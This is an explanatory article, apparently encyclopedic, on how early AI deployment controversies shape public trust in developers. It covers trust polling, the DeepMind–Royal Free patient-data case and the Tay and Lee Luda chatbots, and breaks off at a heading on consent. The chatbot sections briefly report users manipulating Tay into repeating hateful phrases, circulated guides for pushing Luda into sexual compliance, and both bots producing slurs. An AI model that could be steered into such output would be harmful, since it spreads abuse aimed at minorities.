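# How early deployment controversies shape long-run public trust in AI developers

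## What trust in an AI developer means and how it is measured

AI developers are the companies and laboratories that build artificial intelligence systems, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Since the mid-2010s, several have faced a public backlash when they first introduced a system to patients, the police, road users or chatbot users. These episodes run from DeepMind's hospital data deal of 2015 to the OpenAI incidents of 2026. Surveys and experiments can partly show whether such an episode still affects public trust years later, once it is clear what counts as an episode and what "trust" means.

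A deployment controversy is public criticism that begins when a developer puts an AI system, or the data deal behind it, into real use. The term overlaps with "AI incident", which has no agreed definition. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares two definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, counts alleged harms and near-harms to people, property or the environment involving an AI system. AIAAIC, a repository that also covers controversies, counts sudden events that become public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that repositories with different definitions may capture different events, so incident counts depend on which repository is used.

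An incident involves harm or the threat of it, while a controversy involves public criticism, whether or not the critics are right. A hospital's deal to share patient records with a developer may make the front pages even if nobody's health suffers. A system may also injure someone without the public hearing of it.

Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on a developer to act competently and in the public's interest. A developer is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance, whatever people believe. People can trust a developer more or less than it deserves, and trust may fall after a scandal simply because they have learned something true about the developer.

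### The technology, the industry, the company and the product

Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that they often use perception, attitude, acceptance and trust interchangeably. The meaning of "trust" alone ranged from confidence that a system works reliably to confidence in the institutions and developers behind it.

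*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents American polling by Morning Consult on trust in AI as a technology, in the industry, and in named brands, as well as on AI use.

| What people are judging | What Morning Consult asked US adults | Result, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a technology | How much they trust AI | 63% trust it only a little or not at all |
| The industry | Whether they trust AI companies to use AI responsibly | 14 points more say no than yes |
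| Named brands | Whether they trust each brand to do the right thing | On average over ten brands, 8.5 points more trust than distrust |
| Use | Whether they use AI chatbots | 49% do |

In the same country and the same spring, the industry as a whole scored negative and the average brand scored positive. Part of the gap must come from the wording, since "use AI responsibly" and "do the right thing" are different standards. Scores also differ between a product and its maker. In the United States, ChatGPT scored 18 points, while the answers for OpenAI work out to 9. A headline that "trust in AI" has fallen could be based on any of these numbers.

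Use is the least reliable measure of trust. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) lists other reasons people use a technology: convenience, an employer's orders, the difficulty of switching, and the lack of an alternative. A chatbot that keeps gaining users after a scandal may therefore still have lost much of the public's trust.

Distrust of AI developers can extend to AI in general. In 68 interviews with students and teachers at a Chinese high school, Lai and colleagues found that worries about privacy, copyright and accountability mostly concerned developers, platforms and regulators, and were separate from judgments of the system itself. But one interviewee distrusted generative AI in general because companies had trained models on artists' work without permission. Spillover occurs when one developer's failure lowers trust in other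 developers or in AI as a whole.

### Net trust

Pollsters often reduce a company's standing to one number. Net trust is the share of people who trust a company minus the share who distrust it, in percentage points. With Morning Consult's answer options the formula is:

net trust = (a lot + some) − (not much + not at all)

In March and April 2026, 17% of US adults trusted Gemini, Google's chatbot, a lot and 21% trusted it some. 8% did not trust it much and 7% did not trust it at all. Net trust, the first two shares minus the last two, was therefore 38 − 15 = 23 points.

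Those four shares add up to 53%. The other 47% said they did not know or had no opinion, and the calculation leaves them out. This can make very different companies look alike. In Laughlin's figures, Meta AI and Anthropic both had a net trust of 8, but 32% of adults had no opinion of Meta AI, compared with 73% for Anthropic. Among those with an opinion, about 56% trusted Meta AI and about 65% trusted Anthropic.

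People with no opinion matter even more when net trust changes. Suppose that a scandal introduces a little-known developer to the public, and a tenth of all adults move from "no opinion" to "not at all". Net trust falls by ten points, although nobody who used to trust the company has stopped. These adults have formed a first impression, so it would be wrong to report a "loss of trust". Net trust can also hold steady while existing users lose trust, if enough newcomers like the product. For a developer that most people have barely heard of, the separate shares of people who trust it, distrust it and have no opinion are therefore more informative than the net figure.

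### Competence and integrity

Two companies' trust scores can fall by the same amount for different reasons. A competence failure is harm that people attribute to a lack of skill or care, while an integrity failure is harm they attribute to dishonesty or disregard for others. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and the public concludes that the developer tested it poorly, that is a competence failure. If documents come out months later showing that staff had seen the fault and the company released the chatbot anyway, the same advice becomes an integrity failure, because the category depends on what people believe about the cause.

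Research on trust has long made this distinction. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, cite a 1995 scheme that divides the grounds for trust into ability, benevolence and integrity. James and Marks (2006), in *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, explain the distinction in terms of intention, saying that an honourable person does not mean to exploit someone's trust and a competent person would not do so by accident. The distinction seems to fit companies better than machines. When Lai and colleagues had 455 Chinese respondents rate generative AI tools, the two statements about integrity did not form a separate group in the statistical analysis, but mostly grouped with the statements about capability.

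White and Johnson (2010), in *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers*, combined seven studies and found support for the idea that people judge hazard managers on three things: how well they tell safe situations from dangerous ones, how readily they assume danger when unsure, and how open they are about what happens. This is relevant to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems early and in stages so that developers and society learn from use, because a developer that works this way accepts some public errors in order to learn. People who expect a hazard manager to err on the side of caution may well distrust the developer for these errors, though openness about them could count in its favour.

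### Slovic's asymmetry

The best-known reason to expect lasting damage to trust comes from research on nuclear power. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that people build trust slowly and can lose it over a single mishap. Bad news lowers trust more than equally strong good news raises it, an effect called the trust asymmetry. Bad news tends to be a specific incident, such as an accident or a lie, whereas good performance is not a distinct event. Slovic asked, for example, how many positive events a day of safe operation at a nuclear plant contains. People also tend to find bad news more credible, and once they distrust someone, they interpret later news in light of that distrust. Slovic argued that distrust is a side effect of participatory democracy, amplified by technological and social changes, rather than a result of public ignorance.

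The evidence came from a questionnaire described in *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998). Respondents read 45 hypothetical news events about a fictitious nuclear plant in their own community and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management, as though it were the only event. Eiser and White report a re-analysis of the answers on a scale from −7 to +7, in which bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points and good news raised it by an average of 3.07.

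Falsified records damaged trust the most, and lying to the government and covering up a problem were also among the most damaging events. A serious accident that the staff brought under control had very little effect. Of the good events, a local board with the authority to close the plant raised trust the most.

Still, these were reactions to imagined events on a single occasion. The questionnaire measured how strongly people expected to react but not how long the reaction would last, which is the part of the argument that matters most for an AI company ten years after a scandal.

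Later researchers found that the asymmetry depends heavily on what people thought beforehand. In *New Information and Social Trust*, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) ran two surveys about the nuclear and food industries. People who already distrusted an industry showed less trust after news about it, whether the news was good or bad, and those who distrusted nuclear power also judged bad news more informative than good news. In *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) studied the same question for genetically modified food. According to James and Marks, they found that people inclined to accept the technology reacted less negatively to bad news than its opponents did. Slovic may have found such a strong asymmetry partly because so many people already disliked nuclear power.

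White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, tested that suspicion by comparing nuclear power with the pharmaceutical industry, which respondents viewed less negatively. For nuclear power, bad news again affected trust more than good news did. For pharmaceuticals, good news raised trust more than bad news lowered it. The study was small, and it is unclear which industry AI resembles. AI ranks two places below prescription medicines in Morning Consult's American ranking of distrust for 2026.

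White and Eiser sorted Slovic's 45 news items into single events and general policies, and found that the type of news mattered too. Good news about a policy raised trust by 3.64 points, compared with 2.50 for an event. Bad news about an event lowered trust by 5.10 points, compared with 4.35 for a policy. So a single scandal damages trust badly and a single good deed does little to offset it, but a standing rule that constrains the company offsets more of it.

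Evidence from real events is scarcer and suggests that attitudes are resilient. Eiser and two colleagues happened to send out a survey on nuclear power shortly before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and they questioned the same people again afterwards. Opposition rose, but Eiser and White call the shift modest, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

James and Marks tracked trust in Britain over a longer period, from 1996 to 2002. In the late 1990s, Britain had the "mad cow" crisis, a televised claim that genetically modified potatoes had harmed rats, and the accidental sowing of unapproved modified seed on up to 600 farms. The share of British respondents with confidence in those responsible for biotechnology fell from 40.19% in 1996 to 34.39% in 1999, then rose to 50.30% by 2002. The fall fits the asymmetry argument, but the rebound is hard to reconcile with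 it. However, press coverage became more favourable after 1999, and none of the feared harms from biotechnology had materialised, so trust may recover less easily from a scandal in which the harm was real.

### How an event can change the law and leave opinion alone

A controversy can damage a developer without changing public opinion. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that puts an issue on lawmakers' agenda. Birkland's *After Disaster* studies earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events.

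The mechanism depends mostly on attention. An accident makes legislators look at a subject they had left to specialists. Advocates know the interest will fade, so they quickly present an existing proposal as the remedy. If political conditions suit the proposal, it passes. The average voter doesn't have to change their mind for this to happen. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, gives the USA Patriot Act as the model case. Congress passed it soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks began work more than a year after they took place.

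Whether a new law tightens or loosens restrictions may depend more on who holds power than on the event that prompted it. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) found that in US states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws that loosen gun restrictions doubles in the year after a mass shooting. It found no significant effect on laws that tighten restrictions.

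Birkland has since qualified the original theory. A focusing event does not guarantee a change in policy, and people can credit it with changes that were already under way. The political scientists Baumgartner and Jones judged the civilian nuclear option in the United States to be practically dead by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident that many people believe ended the industry. Similarly, a stricter regulatory posture towards AI (a greater readiness to investigate, restrict, fine or license it) is not in itself evidence that the public has lost trust.

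### What would show a lasting effect

To show that a controversy did lasting damage to trust, researchers must ask the same question before and after it, because a change of wording can turn a negative result into a positive one, as Morning Consult's figures show. The samples must also be large enough to detect the change. With 1,000 respondents in each survey, Gemini's net trust would have to move by about six points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

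Estimating how a controversy affected trust in a company requires a comparison company or country, because trust in technology firms changes for many reasons. The estimate is the change in trust for the company in the controversy minus the change for the comparison. If trust in the company falls six points while trust in a similar firm falls four, the estimated effect is a two-point drop. If the controversy also reduced trust in the comparison firm, which is called spillover, this method underestimates the damage. A country where the story got little coverage may then be a better comparison.

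Finally, a study of long-run trust needs a follow-up years later. A researcher who stopped at the 1999 British biotechnology data would have reported clear damage to trust, but that damage was gone by 2002. The data series had no comparison country, so it cannot be used to establish why the damage disappeared.

Most AI deployment controversies lack at least one of these. Measurements of trust from before the controversy are especially rare, since pollsters have little reason to ask about a company that few people know.

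## DeepMind and the Royal Free hospital records, 2015 onwards

In July 2015, doctors from the Royal Free, a group of three London hospitals in Britain's publicly funded National Health Service (NHS), asked DeepMind to build software that would warn them when a patient's kidneys were failing. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory owned by Google, had never provided health care. The controversy that followed was about patients' records, not any harm from the software. It is well documented because a regulator, a firm of auditors and two courts all examined the same events.

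### The agreement and the app

University College London had been working on a similar warning system with the Royal Free's data but dropped it in 2015, according to the High Court judgment in a later lawsuit, *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor* (Williams, 2023). Google UK and the Royal Free signed an information sharing agreement on about 29 September that year. In October the hospital redirected the university's live data feed to DeepMind and sent a one-off copy of up to four years of older records.

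The feed consisted of standard electronic messages that a hospital's systems produce for events such as a patient's admission, test result or discharge. A message could contain the patient's name, address and date of birth, and some included a clinician's typed notes. The records covered about 1.6 million people. Both sides in the lawsuit agreed that nobody had asked these patients for consent, told them about the transfer or given them a chance to opt out.

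The app, Streams, ran on iPhones that only certain clinicians could use. It tracked a patient's creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, and applied a decision tree published by the NHS. If the levels changed in a worrying way, Streams sent an alert and showed the clinician the patient's history. The decision tree used no AI. Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, complained that neither DeepMind nor the Royal Free had properly explained why an AI company should build such an app.

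The contract allowed DeepMind to build not only kidney alerts but also tools for diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". In October 2015 it applied for ethical approval to predict kidney injury with machine learning. It received approval but, by its own account, never pursued the project. In January 2016 it signed a five-year memorandum with the hospital about a wide-ranging partnership. The memorandum became public only that June, after a freedom of information request.

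DeepMind announced Streams on 24 February 2016 without mentioning how many patient records it held. *New Scientist* revealed the scale of the transfer on 29 April. Google replied that DeepMind was only developing a kidney app and would not use everything the contract allowed. In May, seven months after the transfer began, the hospital pointed out that patients could opt out.

Streams had gone into live tests without the registration that medical devices need, and in July 2016 DeepMind stopped using it for several months until it was registered. In November 2016 the parties replaced their contract. *NDG Covering Letter* (Powis, 2016), written by the hospital's medical director, lists two new agreements with DeepMind itself and a letter ending the old one with Google UK. Clinicians began using Streams in live care in February 2017.

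The new contract is probably the clearest effect of the controversy. It came ten months before the first contract was due to run out, while regulators were investigating. DeepMind later conceded that the first contract should have been much more detailed.

### Whether testing an app is "direct care"

Hospital patients expect the staff treating them to see their records. Under British rules, they therefore give implied consent to the sharing of information for their direct care, which means preventing, investigating or treating illness in an identified individual. For other purposes, a hospital generally needs explicit consent or approval under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006. The Royal Free had neither, so its case depended on the claim that DeepMind was helping to care for every patient in the dataset.

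The hospital said that acute kidney injury affected more than one in six in-patients. As Powles and Hodson reconstruct the argument, any patient might develop the condition, so DeepMind needed everyone's history ready in case of an alert. They replied that, by the same logic, DeepMind could hold the records of everyone in the NHS. The dataset included people who had never had the relevant blood test, people who had been discharged years earlier, and people who had died. Powles and Hodson proposed that Streams fetch a patient's history only after the patient had had the blood test.

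At various times between December 2015 and December 2016, Royal Free clinicians tested Streams by comparing its alerts with their own diagnoses, using real patients' data. Cían Hughes, a doctor central to developing the app, told the High Court that these tests involved the records of roughly 200 to 300 people under the kidney team's care. DeepMind had designed the app with invented data. The other patients' records were in the database, but nobody opened them through Streams during the tests. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, nevertheless counted all 1.6 million patients, and data protection law treats storing and formatting records as processing.

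Dame Fiona Caldicott, who advised the health service on confidentiality as National Data Guardian, rejected the direct care argument. She concluded in February 2017 that the copying had an "inappropriate legal basis", according to *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law*, a press release from medConfidential, a campaign group that had complained to her and the ICO in June 2016. The ICO agreed. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the regulator reasoned that the hospital could have asked patients for consent and could have tested the app with far less data.

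The hospital's auditors, the law firm Linklaters, then reopened the question and concluded in May 2018 that the Royal Free had not breached its duty of confidence, because testing could count as an aspect of direct care. Caldicott wrote to the ICO that August to disagree.

The hospital's argument is at least plausible for the few hundred patients the kidney team was treating at the time, but it is weak for everyone else. Checking whether an app works may help future patients, but if that counts as direct care for the person whose record is in the database, it is hard to see what wouldn't. The High Court judge thought some of the disputed uses were direct care and others were not, and the Court of Appeal later found that it did not need to distinguish between them.

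### The ruling of July 2017

On 3 July 2017, the ICO ruled that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act 1998 by breaching four of its eight principles. Digital Health's *Royal Free and Google DeepMind trial did not comply with DPA* and Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law* describe the objections, which correspond roughly to the principles as follows.

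| Principle | What the ICO objected to |
|---|---|
| First: fair and lawful processing | Patients did not know about the testing, and it was not direct care |
| Third: no excessive data | The hospital had not shown that it needed to supply 1.6 million records |
| Sixth: respect for people's rights | Patients could not object to something they had not heard about |
| Seventh: security | The contract with DeepMind did not go far enough |

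The ruling was against the hospital because the Act places most legal duties on the data controller, which decides why and how to process personal data. A data processor acts on the controller's instructions. Powles and Hodson had argued that DeepMind had enough discretion over the data to count as a joint controller, whatever its label in the contract. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, decided that the Royal Free was the controller and DeepMind only its processor.

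*ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, a commentary by the law firm A&O Shearman, argues that DeepMind's involvement was largely a distraction, because the hospital would have made most of the same mistakes if it had built and tested the kidney app Streams itself. That seems right as a matter of law, and the legal blame did go to the hospital. But much of the public criticism was about Google, and an app that the hospital had built in-house would hardly have made international news.

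The ICO asked the Royal Free to sign an undertaking, a formal promise to correct the problems. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the hospital had to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, complete a privacy assessment and commission an audit. It could keep using Streams in the meantime.

The ICO did not issue a fine, although it could impose penalties of up to £500,000. SCL's *Royal Free and the Road to Hell* (2017), a legal commentary published the same day, questioned this because Gloucester City Council was having to pay £100,000 for its own data protection lapse. According to A&O Shearman, the law allowed a fine only for breaches likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and it would have been hard to show that this one met the test. Other developers could reasonably have concluded that a deal like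 this carried little financial risk.

### The criticism and DeepMind's reply

In an article published four months before the ruling, Powles and Hodson objected above all to the gap between what DeepMind told the public and what it had signed. DeepMind promised repeatedly that Royal Free data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services, but Powles and Hodson found little or no legal basis for that promise in the contract. DeepMind and the hospital had not consulted the ICO or the bodies that oversee medical devices and health research before the transfer. The only outside check beforehand was a self-assessment form about computer security, and the hospital began its privacy assessment after signing the agreement.

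Hodson had broken the original story at *New Scientist*, so the article should be read as a critic's case against the deal. But most of its main factual claims have held up. In its chronology, the High Court also describes a broad contract and patients who knew nothing about it.

DeepMind replied on the day of the ruling in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*. The company said it had concentrated almost entirely on tools that nurses and doctors wanted and had not seen its work as something patients and the public should help to shape. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better," it wrote. It also admitted underestimating the complexity of the NHS and people's possible fears about a large technology company working in health care.

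DeepMind was admitting to a failure of competence, in that it had moved too fast in a field it did not understand. Its critics saw something closer to a failure of integrity, because the company had publicly described a narrow project while holding a broad private contract. Both readings fit the known facts. Research on the trust asymmetry suggests that the critics' reading would damage trust more if the public accepted it.

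Not all of the improvements DeepMind listed were responses to the controversy. It had begun to publish its NHS contracts and had held a public event in September 2016, which both look like responses. But the company had announced its panel of nine independent reviewers alongside Streams in February 2016, two months before the *New Scientist* report, so the panel wasn't a reaction to that story. DeepMind said it had invited the reviewers "long before" any criticism from regulators or the media, which exaggerates a two-month gap.

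DeepMind's research projects with other hospitals are a similar case. Moorfields Eye Hospital supplied a million anonymised eye scans, and DeepMind sought research approval and was clear about the purpose. Powles and Hodson gave the company credit for this. However, Moorfields had approved work on anonymised data in October 2015, before the Royal Free scandal broke. The scandal may have influenced the July 2016 announcement, but it did not prompt the decision to anonymise the data.

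### Streams moves to Google

In November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google's new health division, a change that ended the independent review panel. Powles and Hodson had doubted the panel from the start, because DeepMind had chosen its members and the panel had published no minutes by January 2017. Its end showed a more basic weakness, which was that the company could remove its own overseer through an internal reorganisation.

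The move was also hard to reconcile with DeepMind's 2016 promise that the data would never be associated with Google products, since Streams was about to become one. Hospitals still controlled the records, and moving a team within the same group does not by itself connect anyone's blood tests to a Google account. But many patients would have taken the promise to mean that DeepMind stood between their records and Google, which was no longer true after the move.

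The Royal Free stopped using Streams to detect kidney injury in about November 2019. Google moved to retire the app in 2021, and the hospital had stopped using it entirely by 31 January 2023. Nothing in the High Court judgment suggests that the controversy caused this. DeepMind reported that, within weeks of the app's introduction, nurses said it saved them up to two hours a day. Hughes estimated that it had sent 52,000 kidney alerts.

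In later years, DeepMind wrote better contracts and became more open about them, but the commitments that depended on its independence from Google lasted only until Google moved the health team out of DeepMind.

### The Prismall lawsuit

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, tried to win compensation for everyone whose records DeepMind had received. His first claim, in September 2021, relied on data protection law. He dropped it after the Supreme Court rejected a similar mass claim over the tracking of iPhone users in *Lloyd v Google*. In April 2022 he sued Google and DeepMind again, for misuse of private information. The High Court threw the claim out in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal on 11 December 2024.

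The outcome depended on the type of lawsuit. Prismall brought a representative action, in which one person sues on behalf of a group without asking each member to join. English procedure allows this only if everyone in the group has "the same interest" in the claim. Both sides accepted that each of the 1.6 million patients therefore had to have a realistic chance of winning (Sharp, Davies and Dingemans, 2024, *Prismall v Google UK Ltd*). The whole action would fail if any type of patient in the group had no case.

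The courts therefore considered the weakest claim that anyone in the group might have. They imagined a patient who went to hospital once, for nothing sensitive, whose record contained little or no information about the condition, and who suffered no distress from the transfer. The patient might also have made the whole visit public. The appeal judges gave the example of someone who posts on social media about going to Chase Farm hospital with a suspected broken leg that turns out to be only bruised.

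A claimant must first show a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious enough intrusion. The judges said that patients normally have such an expectation for medical notes that identify them, but not in every case. Because the imagined patient with the bruised leg would not meet this test, the claim failed for all 1.6 million people, including those whose records held far more sensitive information.

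Prismall could not save the claim by describing the stronger cases. Evidence about one patient's illness or distress would have shown that the patients' interests differed, and the rules for representative actions would then have excluded the claim. The judges accepted that such claims will always be very difficult to bring. 5 Essex Chambers wrote in *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025) that the decision had probably ended them in this area of law.

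The appeal judgment did not clear DeepMind. The judges said they were not deciding whether patients had valid claims, and both sides accepted that individual claims might succeed if patients brought them in time. Google's lawyers had pointed to press interviews by two patients to show that some patients make their treatment public. One of the two, Prismall, had spoken about a liver transplant while supporting an organ donation campaign. The judges called this argument "not an attractive one", given that Google had taken large quantities of records without patients' knowledge.

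Nine years after the transfer, no regulator had penalised DeepMind and no court had decided whether it misused the records. Few individuals would pay for a lawsuit over losing control of a hospital record, so in practice the patients had no remedy.

### Project Nightingale

Google faced a similar controversy in the United States. In November 2019, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ascension, a large hospital chain, was giving Google identifiable records on millions of patients under a programme called Project Nightingale. Neither company had told the patients or their doctors. Both said the arrangement was lawful because American health privacy law lets hospitals share records with their contractors. Federal officials opened an inquiry.

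The Ascension deal closely resembled the Royal Free one. In both, a hospital group kept formal control of the data, a Google company processed it, and the public found out from a journalist. DeepMind had written in 2017 that failing to publicise its work from the start was a mistake, and its health team was part of Google by 2019, but Google did not apply that lesson to Ascension.

### care.data and the opt-outs

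The failure of care.data, an earlier NHS England scheme, contributed at least as much as DeepMind did to later British distrust of health data projects. The scheme was meant to copy records from family doctors into a central database for uses that included research. Many patients had never heard of it, and others feared that companies would get hold of the data. NHS England paused it in early 2014 after public protests, and the government closed it in July 2016. Powles and Hodson called the failure "profoundly damaging" and thought it made the silence of DeepMind and the Royal Free inexcusable, since everyone in the field had just seen the damage secrecy could cause.

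The national data opt-out, which lets patients in England refuse the use of their confidential records for research and planning, resulted from care.data. The government asked Caldicott to work on a new consent model in 2015, before the public knew about the Royal Free deal, and the service opened in May 2018. It carried over the objections patients had registered under the earlier arrangements, so from the first day its count of opt-outs partly reflected distrust from the care.data years.

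The big surge in opt-outs came in 2021, after the government announced a new plan to collect records from family doctors and gave patients only a few weeks to object. More than a million people opted out in June alone, and the government postponed the plan. The size of the response, and its timing within weeks of the announcement and five years after the *New Scientist* report, are good evidence that people were reacting to the new plan. DeepMind may have made some of them more suspicious, but the opt-out total doesn't include people's reasons.

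Opt-outs are also a poor measure of trust in developers. Patients who opt out may distrust the government, the NHS's computer security or private companies in general, and many who distrust all of these never fill in the form. The opt-out also doesn't apply to a patient's own care, so it would not have kept a patient's record out of a project like Streams if the hospital classed the project as direct care, as the Royal Free did.

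Surveys suggest that some people were uneasy about companies using health data before the deal became controversial. In research by the pollster Ipsos MORI for the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, most people accepted that companies might use anonymised health data for research, but a sizeable minority objected whatever the circumstances. That minority cannot have been reacting to the deal, because the research came out in March 2016, a few weeks before the *New Scientist* story, when the deal's details were still secret. The favourable American ratings of Gemini, which Google DeepMind now develops, do not show how the deal affected trust among patients in north London.

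### Palantir and the NHS

The largest recent British dispute over health data is about Palantir, an American data analytics firm. In 2023, NHS England gave a group led by Palantir a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years. Palantir's software runs the Federated Data Platform, which links records across hospitals so that staff can schedule procedures and reduce waiting lists. Unlike the Royal Free deal, this contract was public from the start.

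The contract had a break clause in February 2027, and campaigners spent much of 2026 trying to persuade the government to use it. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *UK reviews its £330M NHS deal with Palantir* that ministers were reviewing the deal after MPs called reliance on Palantir a weakness. In September, the Doctors' Association UK (DAUK, 2026) joined the campaign, asking for evidence of the platform's benefits and a proper look at other suppliers.

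The objections were mostly about Palantir itself. Foxglove's *New Health Secretary Yvette Cooper* (2026), an open letter from a campaign group, cites the company's ties to American defence and intelligence agencies, its support for the Israeli military during the war in Gaza, and its chief executive's backing for the Trump administration's immigration policy. These complaints are about the company's values, so even a platform that worked perfectly would not resolve them. They have little to do with the issue in the Royal Free case, which was consent to testing an app.

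Distrust of the company may also have reduced hospitals' use of its software. Marsden (2026) reports in *Palantir's controversial NHS contract* that officials had warned that Palantir's political reputation would affect how many hospitals took up the software, and that many hospitals were reluctant to use it. But doubts about the software's performance were growing at the same time, and Foxglove wrote in its letter that many hospitals reportedly did not find it useful. It is therefore hard to say how much of the reluctance came from distrust and how much from dissatisfaction with the product.

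Ministers concluded that removing Palantir early would be too disruptive. On 16 November 2026, the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would run until 2029 and that the search for a successor would begin in the second half of 2027. Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, reports that foreign firms will be able to bid, but Frith did not say whether Palantir could.

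Campaigners disagreed about whether they had won. Good Law Project celebrated the March 2029 end date for Palantir's FDP contract in *WIN* (2026). Writing for Foxglove, Hegarty (2026) objected in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that ministers could have ended the contract and had instead given Palantir two more years. Palantir welcomed the decision and promised to invest more in Britain.

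## Two chatbots withdrawn soon after launch: Tay in 2016 and Lee Luda in 2021

The Royal Free went on using Streams for years after the ICO ruled against it, but two chatbots that caused scandals were withdrawn within three weeks of launch. Microsoft shut down Tay, its Twitter chatbot, within a day of releasing it in March 2016. ScatterLab, a South Korean start-up, suspended Lee Luda in January 2021, 19 days after its release. Both chatbots had produced racist and other hateful messages. But Microsoft had misjudged how strangers would treat Tay, while ScatterLab, which had little else to sell, had built Lee Luda from people's private conversations.

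### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft gave Tay the persona of a young American woman and designed it to adapt to what people wrote to it. The company had released another chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a newspaper report that millions of young Chinese people exchanged messages with XiaoIce every day. That success encouraged Microsoft to try something similar in the United States.

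A group of Twitter users soon found that they could make Tay echo them, most simply by telling it to repeat a phrase, which it then posted under its own name. Within hours, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the account was parroting racially and politically charged remarks and then generating its own, so blocking the repeat trick would not have solved the whole problem. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets before its suspension, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Over 16 hours, that is about 100 a minute, too many for staff to read before they went out.

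Microsoft first blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". A day later Peter Lee, head of its research division, published an apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Lee still described a coordinated attack, but took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one.

Lee also wrote that the company "cannot fully predict all possible human interactive misuses without learning from mistakes". This is the case for iterative deployment, made years before OpenAI became known for it. Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* (2025) describes a 2017 reply by Wolf and colleagues, who argued that software that learns from the public is dangerous by design, so developers should limit its contact with the public until they have tested it thoroughly. Wolf and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument here.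 Some misuse is hard to predict, but developers could have predicted before a public release that people on Twitter in 2016 would try to make a chatbot say something racist.

Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, came out in December 2016 and avoided politics and religion. Tay is an obvious reason for that restriction. In 2017 the company set up an internal committee on AI ethics, Aether, and in 2019 an Office of Responsible AI, which reviews sensitive uses of the technology. Tay is a weaker explanation for the committee, since a company selling AI to governments and hospitals had plenty of other reasons to want one. Despite the new reviews, Microsoft ran into trouble again with its Bing chatbot in 2023.

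### How private messages became Luda's replies

ScatterLab, founded in 2011, made apps that analysed people's conversations. One of them, Science of Love, gave dating advice. Users uploaded their chats with a partner on KakaoTalk, the messaging app that over 90% of South Koreans use, and Science of Love assessed the relationship.

From February 2020, ScatterLab also used these chats to build Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the company trained the model on around 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users, without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. It also put 100 million messages written by women in their twenties into a database of possible replies. When someone wrote to Luda, the system selected one of these messages as the reply.

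This design probably explains both why Luda sounded natural and why it went wrong. Its replies were sentences that real people had typed to someone they knew, and some contained real names, home addresses and bank account details. The hateful remarks may well have come from private chats too.

Consent was also a problem because only one person in each conversation had uploaded it. The other person had no agreement with ScatterLab and no way to find out that the company held their messages.

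Luda went live on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 and attracted more than 750,000 users. The first controversy came a week later, over a post on a male-dominated forum about sexualising the chatbot. Others circulated guides to getting it to obey sexual commands. Then people began sharing its remarks about minorities. Luda called lesbians "disgusting" in one chat, according to The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021). In others it used a racial slur for Black people and expressed hatred of transgender people. It also gave hostile replies about pregnant women and disabled people.

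ScatterLab's first response was defensive. *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster*, a Korean press report from that January, quotes the company's explanation that its algorithm looked for the best response in context and that it had been unable to prevent every inappropriate conversation. The article also mentions Tay, which had shown the need to guard against what users feed a chatbot after launch. That lesson would have helped with only part of Luda's trouble, because much of it was already in the data before launch.

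On 8 January 2021, ScatterLab issued a statement defending the service. It suspended Luda on 11 January, after the allegations had spread from hate speech to privacy. On 15 January it promised to destroy Luda's database and model once the official investigations ended, as Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. ("Iruda" is another spelling of the chatbot's name.) However, ScatterLab would delete the original chats from Science of Love only for users who asked.

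### The ruling on consent

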